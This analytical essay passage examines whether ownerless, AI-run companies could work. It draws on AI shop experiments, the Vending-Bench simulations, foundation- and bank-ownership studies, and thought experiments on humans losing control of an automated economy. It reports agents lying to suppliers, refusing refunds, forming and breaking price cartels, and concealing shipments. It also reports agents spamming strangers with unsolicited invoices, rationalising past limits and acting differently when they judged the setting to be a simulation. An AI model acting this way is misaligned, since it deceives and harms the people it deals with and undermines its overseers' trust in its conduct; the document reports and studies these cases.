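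The government could reverse that decision by raising the fine above $100 million or the chance of detection above 25 per cent. But the software would also gain from hiding the waste. Halving the chance of detection would reduce the expected fine by $2 million, so the software would pay up to that much to hide it. If the company had too few assets to pay the fine, the fine would deter it even less.

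The founder could instead make legality a fixed constraint. The software would discard every illegal option, then choose the most profitable of the rest. It would reject dumping whether the saving was $10 million or $10 billion, and it would have no reason to pay for concealment, because hidden dumping is still illegal. Delaware law already bars human managers from breaking the law for profit.

A constraint to obey the law does not prevent lawful harm. If the factory could save $9 million by sending its waste to a country that allows dumping, the software would send it there, even if the harm there was also $30 million. The software would also have to judge doubtful cases, because it could hardly do business if it refused every action that carried the slightest legal risk.

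The objective could also include the harm. If each dollar of harm counted as 25 cents of lost profit, dumping in the river would score $6 million minus $7.5 million, and the software would reject it. Dumping abroad would still score $1.5 million, and the software would reject it only if the weight rose above 30 cents. But someone has to estimate the harm, and outsiders would find it hard to check the software's own estimate.

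### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, put a version of Anthropic's Claude model in charge of a small office shop. The agent, called Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people delivered the goods and filled the shelves. In the first phase, Claudius was good at finding specialist suppliers, but staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

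Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better records and wider access to the web. The business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A company that replaced its board with a second copy of its AI manager could have the same problem.

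Both agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, far below California's minimum wage. The agents backed down when people corrected them. A requirement to obey the law in their objective would have helped only if they had also checked the law.

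When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shop in their newsroom, it did much worse. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which ruined the business. The reporters were trying to trick the software, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary trade, though a real company would also have some dishonest customers.

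In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to make a profit while spending less than $100,000. It chose the stock, designed the interior and hired two people, but forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent was $7,500 a month for three years, which is $90,000 a year, not including stock.

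By August, Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). In September, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs had not expected the shop to make much money, and Barmann saw no clear purpose for it except to promote Andon Labs.

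Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona obtained permits, set up accounts with bakeries and recruited staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in about four weeks the café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required, and on some days it failed to order bread. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) was more favourable about the first two weeks. The café's first month included the cost of opening and is too short a period to show whether it could make a profit.

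All of these businesses had human support that an ownerless company might lack. Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything, and people helped Luna with its lease and permits. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employed the shop's workers and guaranteed their pay. The shops are evidence about how software makes business decisions, but they do not show that it could keep a company going alone.

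### A simulated year

Andon Labs has also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which makes it easier to compare models. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. Under the model's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

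In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* compared the latest models over six runs each. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. The table also includes conduct in the Arena, a version of the test in which several models run competing machines at the same location.

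| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
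| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

These are large profits on $500, and progress has been fast, since Grok 4.3 finished with only $35. But the profits are still well below the roughly $63,000 Epoch AI estimates for a strong human strategy. Model fees also matter for such a small business, as a simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

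The most profitable model was also the most honest in the table, so a model does not have to lie to do well in this test. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models and earned less.

### What the models did to suppliers and customers

Suppliers were often deceived because a false quote from a competitor can lower a price without immediate consequences. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soft drink but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

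Customers lost out mainly on refunds. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. Refunds illustrate an incomplete objective. Each one lowers the bank balance at once, while the benefit of a good reputation comes later and may not come before the year ends.

### Price collusion

Language models can raise prices together without discussing it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4-based agents compete on price in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Their prices and profits still ended up above the competitive level.

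In Andon Labs' Arena, the models can email their rivals, and several used email to form open cartels. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Opus 5 made truces with its rivals that harmed customers, then harmed the rivals too by breaking them. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

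Opus 5 at one point identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between competitors. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, as one would expect if it treated the ban as a fixed limit.

Even that limit would not prevent everything Fish and her colleagues observed. American law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, but it allows competitors to independently match each other's high prices. Two storage companies whose software obeyed the law could still overcharge their customers without discussing prices.

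### How far the instructions explain the conduct

The simulation itself may encourage misconduct, because no real people get hurt. In slides from a talk, published by the AI Engineer conference (2026), Andon Labs says that models behave differently in simulations. It quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Simulated suppliers also cannot sue, so the tests leave out one of a real company's main reasons to be honest.

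An experiment with real money suggests that artificial settings are only part of the explanation. In August 2026, seven models were each given $300, a computer, an email address and a bank account for 72 hours, and told to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. The experiment cost about $360 in real transactions and $2,800 in model fees.

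Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software. When email providers limited its messages, it sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who had not ordered anything, because the payment company Stripe would email the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and repeatedly sent them advertisements for a CV service. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned of complaints, and cancelled all the invoices.

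A model can reason its way around a limit expressed in words. Qwen, for example, considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive, then decided that it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar rationalisations and suggests that models look for justifications when their training has rewarded bad behaviour. A founder who told the software to act ethically would be relying on it to classify its own actions honestly.

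Models given the same profit instruction in Vending-Bench 2 behaved very differently, so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation. Training must account for much of the difference between Astra, which never lied, and GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic also suspects that training made Claudius generous, because the company had trained the underlying model to be helpful and the agent treated customers like friends.

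But the wording of the instructions matters too. Fish and her colleagues gave the same model different instructions. The agents set lower prices when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales than when it emphasized long-term profit. Mona, which was told to run a profitable café and be friendly, ordered too many gloves, but no fraud was reported. This is weaker evidence, because Mona also used a different model and did a different job.

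### Whether the goals lasted

Early agents often lost track of their business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs of the original simulation, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Some agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates. Others fell into "meltdown" loops, in which they pursued something irrelevant and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, filled up.

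Memory was a more likely cause at the Stockholm café, where a member of Andon Labs' staff thought Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. Claudius and Seymour Cash drifted in another way, sometimes spending the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions. People could also redirect them. One employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to reverse the decision.

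The best recent models are much steadier. Andon Labs reports that the leading models in Vending-Bench 2 use tools at a consistent rate throughout the simulated year and show no decline in performance. This is good evidence that software can pursue one simple goal through thousands of messages. But a year is short for a company meant to last indefinitely, and a bank balance is much easier to keep track of than a mission to preserve scientific data.

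An agent's notes can also make bad conduct persist. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, so one decision became a policy for later ones. If the storage company's software did the same, it might keep following a rule the founder never approved, long after the reason for the rule had gone.

Replacing the software may change a company's conduct more than any drift within a single run. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 in none, although both models had the same task. A storage company that switched from one to the other could start treating its rivals differently with the same written objective. The founder could forbid such updates, but the company would then have to compete using ageing software, and might have to close if the developer withdrew the old model.

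## Whether a company without owners would survive in the market

Even if the software running a company keeps to its goals, the company still has to earn enough to pay for its servers. Economists have usually expected companies without owners to struggle, because owners have a reason to watch over a business, can replace bad managers, and supply money that the business can afford to lose. An ownerless company would need substitutes for all of this.

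### What owners do, and what could replace them

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained why owners monitor, using the example of two men loading cargo together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to leave more of the lifting to the other. A supervisor can watch them, but the supervisor may be lazy too. Their solution is to let the supervisor keep whatever remains after the team has been paid, so if better supervision adds $100 a day, the supervisor earns it.

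The storage company's software can supervise its technician cheaply by logging every repair. Supervising the software is harder. A second program could audit its contracts and test its backups, but Anthropic's shop experiment suggested that two agents built on the same model share blind spots. An outside auditor paid 10 per cent of any waste it found would have a good reason to look, since finding an unnecessary $300,000 contract would earn it $30,000. But the managing software could dismiss the auditor or ignore its findings, unless the founder had ruled this out in the operating agreement before she left.

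Creditors watch a company too, but mainly for signs that it will fail to repay them. While the company is solvent, they have little reason to prevent waste.

Shareholders can also sell to someone who will run the company better. Henry Manne described this in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). If a company is worth $6 million under its present managers and would be worth $10 million under good ones, a bidder can buy it for $7 million, replace the managers and gain $3 million. The threat of a bid may make other managers more careful. Nobody can make such a bid for the storage company, because it has no shares.

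Competition would eventually remove a bad program by driving the company out of business, but this could take a long time. A company with $10 million in reserve could lose $500,000 a year for 20 years. If it had shareholders, they might have taken much of that reserve as dividends, and the company would then have failed sooner. The founder could instead require the company to replace its software after three years of losses. She would then have to decide in advance how to choose the replacement, and the existing program might avoid a third year of losses by postponing repairs.

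Risk capital is harder to replace. Henry Hansmann, a law professor, argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that a company financed entirely by loans would tempt whoever controlled it to gamble with the lenders' money. Lenders therefore want someone else to bear the first losses. The founder's gift and the company's retained profits can absorb those losses. If the storage company has $1 million of its own and borrows another $1 million, it can lose half its assets before the lender loses anything.

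The company cannot add to this cushion by selling shares to people, because it would then have owners. Even non-voting shares would give their holders a claim on the profits. The company can therefore grow only as fast as its profits and its lenders allow.

### Foundations that own companies

Some large companies have operated for decades without ordinary owners. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares late in his or her career. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, reported that such foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since 1882.

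Most of these foundations have boards that choose their own successors. Directors receive fixed pay, and outsiders normally cannot remove them. A government regulator can replace them for gross violations of the law or the foundation's charter, but not for poor profits. Several studies have found companies under such boards to be about as profitable as other Danish companies, although the standard theory predicts that they will be badly run.

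Hansmann and Thomsen give three reasons for caution when comparing foundation-owned companies with ordinary ones. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the comparison. Foundation-owned companies may also show high average returns because they lack the money for projects that are worthwhile but less profitable. Finally, smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than other companies, and larger ones better.

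Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, estimated that a Danish foundation-owned company had a 30 per cent chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other companies. Part of this gap arises because founders often create the foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never enter the group. But even among companies that reached 30, 80 per cent of the ordinary ones had gone by the age of 60, compared with 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones.

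"Gone" includes companies that merged or were sold, so the figures partly reflect the foundations' refusal to sell. After Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for size and profitability, foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family firms to close or merge in a given year. The foundation-owned companies financed an average of 52 per cent of their assets with their own money, compared with 42 per cent for other companies. Having more of its own money would also help an ownerless company, provided its software did not spend it.

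Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020 and found that those controlled by foundations had higher profits and market values than similar companies with other owners. The foundation-controlled companies also made better acquisitions, although economists often expect managers without owners to waste money on takeovers. Several industrial foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped fund the study. German studies disagree about whether foundation-owned companies are more or less profitable than others. *Foundation ownership and firm growth* (Block and Fathollahi, 2022) also cites a finding that share prices rise when a foundation announces that it will reduce its stake, which suggests that investors see foundations as a burden.

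These companies are nevertheless rare. The Carlsberg Foundation has published a very rough estimate of 4,300 worldwide, or 0.002 per cent of all companies. Few founders want to give a successful business away, so the low number does not show that these companies lose in competition. American law also discourages the form, and since 1969 has prevented private foundations from holding more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. Unless their software founded more of them, ownerless companies might be just as rare, because their founders would also have to give them away.

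Hansmann and Thomsen rule out creditors as the replacement for owners in the Danish companies, because these companies have relatively little debt. In their sample of 110 companies, performance was better where the foundation's structure put its board in a position like that of a real owner, for example by keeping it at a distance from the company's managers. They think the most promising explanation is that directors identify with the founder and take pride in looking after the business. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers left sooner after a loss at foundation-owned companies than at family firms, perhaps because it is easier to dismiss an employee than a relative.

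The Danish companies therefore have nobody with a personal claim on the profits, but they are not strictly ownerless, because some people can vote to change the management. Their record is good evidence that a company can prosper when nobody in charge stands to get rich from it. It is much weaker evidence about a company that nobody can correct. Software might be trained to uphold a founder's mission as a Danish director does, but in the tests of AI-run shops, models with the same instructions behaved very differently.

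### Norwegian banks with no owners

Norway's traditional savings banks come closer to the storage company, because they have no shareholder, not even a foundation. Depositors and the local community each choose 37.5 per cent of a bank's governing committee, and employees choose the rest. None of these groups has a right to the profits. *Stakeholder rights and economic performance* (Bøhren and Josefsen, 2013) compared these banks with shareholder-owned commercial banks from 1985 to 2002. Both kinds of bank had access to the same markets and followed the same rules.

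The ownerless banks earned an average of 0.88 per cent a year on their assets, and the commercial banks 0.32 per cent. Most of that difference came from a banking crisis between 1988 and 1992, when the commercial banks did worse because they had taken more risks. In the ten years after the crisis, Bøhren and Josefsen found no significant difference after allowing for size and risk. The commercial banks did better in those years on return on equity and profit margin, which Bøhren and Josefsen consider less suitable measures for banks.

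Bøhren and Josefsen suggest that competition disciplined managers in place of owners. If a bank has strong rivals nearby, its managers must be efficient or lose their jobs when it fails. Over the whole period, differences between types of bank were no longer statistically significant once the study accounted for local competition. But the effect was strongest during the crisis and did not appear in the calmer years afterwards, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

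It does count against one of Hansmann's arguments. He proposed that ownerless firms can survive long after they stop being useful, because they keep all their earnings and nobody can take them over. If that explained the savings banks' survival, they should have been the least profitable of the group, but they were not.

The banks' local ties may also have helped. Ostergaard, Schindele and Vale (2009), in *Social capital and the viability of stakeholder-oriented firms*, found that savings banks were more likely to survive deregulation in communities with high social capital, meaning strong habits of trust and cooperation. They propose that such communities stayed loyal to banks that served local wishes. A storage company with customers around the world could not count on that loyalty.

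Many of the larger savings banks eventually took on owners. From 1988 they could sell certificates that carried votes and a share of the profits. At first the banks that sold them had half the total assets of those that remained wholly ownerless, but by 2002 they had almost three times as much, mainly because some large banks had started selling certificates. Banks with little capital relative to their debts were the most likely to do so. An ownerless bank could evidently earn a normal return, but one that needed more capital often accepted owners to get it.

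### Nonprofits, trusts and blockchain organisations

Fama and Jensen explained nonprofits by their reliance on donations. A donor to a hospital would worry that shareholders might take the gift, so the hospital does better without shareholders. Managers could still waste the money, so nonprofit boards usually include few managers and often include large donors, who serve without pay. Fama and Jensen thought a nonprofit that relied on sales would be at a disadvantage because it has no owners to share in its profits and cannot raise equity.

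The storage company has customers instead of donors, but they have a similar worry, because they cannot easily tell whether their backups exist until they need them. Hansmann has long argued that people trust nonprofits in such situations because nobody in charge can keep the money saved by cutting corners. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did particularly well in fields such as life science, where quality is hard to judge, which gives his argument some support. The storage company could advertise the same advantage, but a ban on taking profits removes a temptation only for people. Software whose score depends on the company's bank balance would still raise its score by neglecting the backups.

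Purpose trusts have also begun to hold businesses. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a trust meant to protect the company's values, and the remaining shares to a nonprofit that receives the surplus. People still run both, and the family is closely involved. Four years is too short a time to show whether a trust can keep a company competitive after its founders are gone.

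Blockchain organisations rely more on software, which can leave their funds open to anyone who gains enough votes. Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, let holders of its tokens vote on changes. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in other digital currencies and used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker then approved a proposal that transferred the project's funds to them, and repaid the loan in the same transaction. The project lost about $180 million. The software had followed its voting rules, and no person had to confirm the payment.

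The storage company is safe from this attack because it has no votes, but it also has no way to replace a bad program. If the founder let customers vote on a replacement, an attacker could open thousands of accounts and choose the new manager. The kind of takeover market Manne described guards against this because the bidder has to buy the owners' shares and then loses money if the company does badly. The Beanstalk attacker needed control for only a moment, and so had little to lose from what happened afterward.

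### Growth through reinvestment

An ownerless company has no shareholders to pay, so it could reinvest all its profit and outgrow a rival that earns the same return but pays dividends. If a company earns a return *r* each year and reinvests a share *s* of its profit, its capital grows by a factor of (1 + *rs*) a year. At a return of 10 per cent with everything reinvested, $1 million becomes about $117 million in 50 years. If the rival pays out 40 per cent of its profit, its capital grows by 6 per cent a year, and $1 million becomes about $18 million.

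The ownerless company could be managed worse than its rival, which earns a 10 per cent return, and still overtake it. At a return of only 8 per cent it would grow 47-fold, and anything above 6 per cent would be enough to overtake the rival.

The calculation assumes that the company can invest its hundredth million as profitably as its first. A storage company would eventually run out of customers who want more storage. The table shows how much $1 million would become after 50 years under different assumptions.

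| Assumption | Company that reinvests everything | Company that pays out 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent return on all capital | $117 million | $18 million |
| The same return, with a 25 per cent tax on profits | $37 million | $9 million |
| 10 per cent on the first $10 million and 4 per cent on the rest, without tax | $54 million | $17 million |

Taxes and diminishing returns shrink the advantage without removing it. An ownerless company could avoid some of the diminishing returns by entering other industries, if its operating agreement allowed it. It would then need software that could evaluate investments in businesses it had never run.

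A more serious objection is that shareholders can reinvest their dividends. If they put the money into other companies that earn 10 per cent, their total wealth also grows 117-fold before tax. Their wealth would grow more slowly than an ownerless company earning 8 per cent only if they spent more than a fifth of their profits. The calculation therefore shows how one company could outgrow another, but not that ownerless companies would come to hold most of the economy's capital. That would depend on how much people spend and how much tax they pay on their dividends.

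Human owners can also forgo dividends, as the owners of many young companies do, and they can raise new money. If a storage company with $1 million has a chance to build a $10 million data centre, its shareholders can sell new shares and start at once. An ownerless company that began with the same $1 million and earned 10 per cent a year would need about 24 years to save $10 million, though it could borrow part of it. In a market where the first large firm attracts most of the customers, a delay of even two years could put the company out of business.

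Bayern suggests that the company could undercut its rivals, but doing so would mean giving up the profit it needs to grow rapidly. A company with $10 million of capital, whose shareholders expect a 10 per cent return, must earn $1 million a year. An ownerless company with the same capital could pass that $1 million on to customers and survive comfortably, but it would then stop growing.

Foundation-owned companies grew more slowly than similar companies in a study by Block and Fathollahi, which matched 204 of them in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 204 others. Their sales grew 2.33 percentage points a year more slowly. If a rival's sales grew 18-fold over 50 years, a company with that much slower growth would grow about sixfold. The difference was largest among the fastest-growing companies, which fits the explanation that foundations avoid the risks of very rapid expansion.

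Foundations avoid those risks because they are chartered to preserve the business, and many also give money to charity. The comparison shows that companies without a personal profit motive do not automatically come to dominate by reinvesting their profits. But a founder could give her software a bolder objective, and an ownerless company built to expand might behave differently. It would also run more of the risks that foundations avoid.

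### Who might take the surplus

A company with a growing surplus and no owner to defend it is an attractive target, because other people can take the surplus gradually without ever claiming to own it. A supplier might overcharge, for example, or a manager might give favours to friends. In an ordinary company, shareholders would lose money from this and could object.

The most familiar danger is that insiders will run the company for their own benefit. Bøhren and Josefsen list how those who control an ownerless bank could do this, through cheap loans for customers, high wages for employees and sponsorship for the community. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* concludes that the lack of owners strengthens other groups, especially employees. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that German foundation-owned companies used more labour than similar firms. Some of this may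 benefit society, since higher wages and lower prices go to people. The storage company has only one technician, so its surplus is more likely to go to outsiders.

A supplier can take some of it by raising prices when switching is expensive. Suppose that moving its files to another server provider would cost the storage company $600,000. If its current provider raises the bill by $200,000 a year, moving would pay for itself in three years. But software that counts only this year's cash would stay and pay the extra $200,000 every year. Any company can get stuck with an expensive supplier, but in most companies an owner who sees profits falling has a reason to ask why.

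The developer of the AI model that manages the company is in a stronger position than other suppliers, because it can change how the company is managed. It could raise its fees, or train the next version of the model to favor the developer's services. If it took most of the company's surplus this way, it would have an owner's income and much of an owner's control without being registered as an owner. Competition between developers would limit the fees. The company could also run a freely available model on its own servers, but it would then have to find and test improvements without the developer's help.

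Rivals have less influence over the software, but they can deceive it. Customers talked Anthropic's shop agent into money-losing discounts, and a competitor could use similar methods to sell the storage company worthless equipment. Better models may resist such tricks, but a determined opponent could try thousands of approaches and would need only one to work. If the fraud succeeded, only the software that had been deceived could decide to sue.

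Danish foundations seem to have largely avoided this kind of loss. Hansmann and Thomsen report very few known cases of directors using a foundation's company to enrich their other businesses. They think one reason may be that foundations must send the authorities audited accounts that disclose transactions involving a conflict of interest. An ownerless American LLC would have no such duty by default, so a founder worried about capture would do well to write one into the operating agreement.

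The state could openly take the surplus through a special tax on ownerless companies. No voter would lose dividends, so the tax might meet less resistance than one on ordinary companies, although customers could pay some of it through higher prices. Governments have also intervened in businesses controlled by charities. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, planned to sell the company. Many local people feared the sale would lead to job losses. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it, and the trustees abandoned the plan.

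Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick (2008) treated the episode as evidence that control by a trust is inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that it was a single incident, and that Hershey's shares outperformed its industry's over the four years around it. The two views are compatible, because a government can steer a company towards local interests without ruining it. The attorney general had this power because the trust was a charity. Legislators would have to create similar powers over an ownerless LLC, and a large surplus that belonged to no voter would give them a reason to.

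## An economy of companies that serve no people

When a supplier or a tax office takes an ownerless company's surplus, people usually end up with some of the money. Some AI safety researchers fear an economy in which people would get nothing, because AI-run companies would trade with and lend to one another. No such economy exists, so the arguments about it are thought experiments, many of which appeared in blog posts and their comments.

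### Alexander's ascended economy

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes an economy of companies that serve no people. It starts with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries let a mother drive her child to soccer practice. Software then replaces the inventor and the chief executive, and robots replace the workers. Each change raises profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner, and the company switches to making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. If this happens in every industry, companies can go on building mines, railways and factories that no person has any use for.

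Companies could do without human customers by selling to each other. Suppose one company makes mining robots out of steel, another uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts either money or the other's product as payment. A robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs enough ore for 15 tonnes before it wears out. At a price of 12 tonnes per robot, the robot maker gains 2 tonnes on each sale and the steel company gains 3. If they turn all the steel into robots, every 10 robots dig enough ore to make 15 new ones, so production can grow even if no person buys steel.

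Alexander raised the main objections himself. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies. Nobody wants a pointless loop of companies that trade only with each other, so nobody would pay to create one, except by accident. He also thought people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". A fund may own a company, and another fund may own that fund, but the chain of ownership should end with a person.

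A zero-member LLC breaks that chain because it has no owners. Alexander considered a similar case, a charity that a rich philanthropist sets up to support mathematical research and that no human controls. He reasoned that it would influence the economy only in proportion to its share of the money. If that share were 0.1 per cent, companies would still mostly serve people.

That proportion could grow. Suppose ownerless companies began with 0.1 per cent of all capital, earned a return of 10 per cent a year and reinvested all of it, while people earned the same return but reinvested only four-fifths. Without taxes or failures, the ownerless companies would hold half of all capital after about 375 years. If AI raised returns to 100 per cent a year, this would take about 66 years.

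Alexander thought the economy was more likely to stop serving people through an accumulation of small errors. A mining company might be a hundred contracts away from the nearest consumer. If each company in the chain delivered 99 per cent of what its customer wanted, and the errors multiplied, only about 37 per cent would be left after a hundred contracts. But customers who receive the wrong goods usually complain or go elsewhere, which corrects many errors before they build up.

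He did not expect this future because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly from a laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch gave competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and start trading with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Once they have robots that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years,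 nearly all the companies' workers have left with generous retirement packages.

At first people have little reason to object, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they would use in an audit. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawyers struggle to show harm, because American competition law focuses on consumer welfare and prices are low. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

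Critch then varies the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome does not depend on who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, no matter who is leading.

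The variations make the story less dependent on any one detail, but they are not independent evidence for it, because Critch chose the same ending for each. His companies also still have boards, and presumably shareholders, so they are not strictly ownerless, though their owners can no longer control them.

### The argument in steps

Combined, the two stories depend on five claims:

1. Automated companies outcompete companies run by people.
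2. Owners lose effective control of the automated companies.
3. The companies stop needing human customers.
4. States go on enforcing the companies' property rights and contracts.
5. People cannot regain control once they recognise the danger.

If each of the five claims is 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent.

Competition may well favour automation, although one reader of Critch's post pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist the change. But competition does not necessarily favour companies without owners. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a person can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible without supervision. Such an owner would not slow the company down and could still collect the money later.

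### The exchange between Critch and Christiano

Critch and Paul Christiano had a long exchange in the comments, mainly about whether owners would lose control. Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI do what the people it works for want), asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production. Such a company would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, and its shareholders would still decide what happened to the proceeds. Competition may force every company to invest efficiently, but it does not determine who eventually benefits from the investment.

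Suppose the storage company still has shareholders and has to reinvest all its profit for 20 years to keep up with its rivals. If the shareholders can then tell the software to pay them, they have lost only the use of the money in the meantime. If the software does not comply, Christiano would blame its misalignment rather than competition.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the software to stop checking. The software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every company's board would like the others to stop doing the same, but they fail to agree, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle. Small losses of alignment can compound, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a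 million times is practically zero.

Christiano disagreed that this software was only slightly misaligned. He considered an AI that keeps its board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment. He therefore expected most progress to come from making each AI system serve its own user. Critch wanted additional researchers to work instead on how companies and countries could reach agreements. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, suggested that people could leave much of that work to AI systems once those systems reliably served their users.

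Critch also argued that selection would favour the wrong companies, because entities whose only plan for their resources is to "acquire more resources" tend to outcompete those with other goals, such as good relationships between people and their children.

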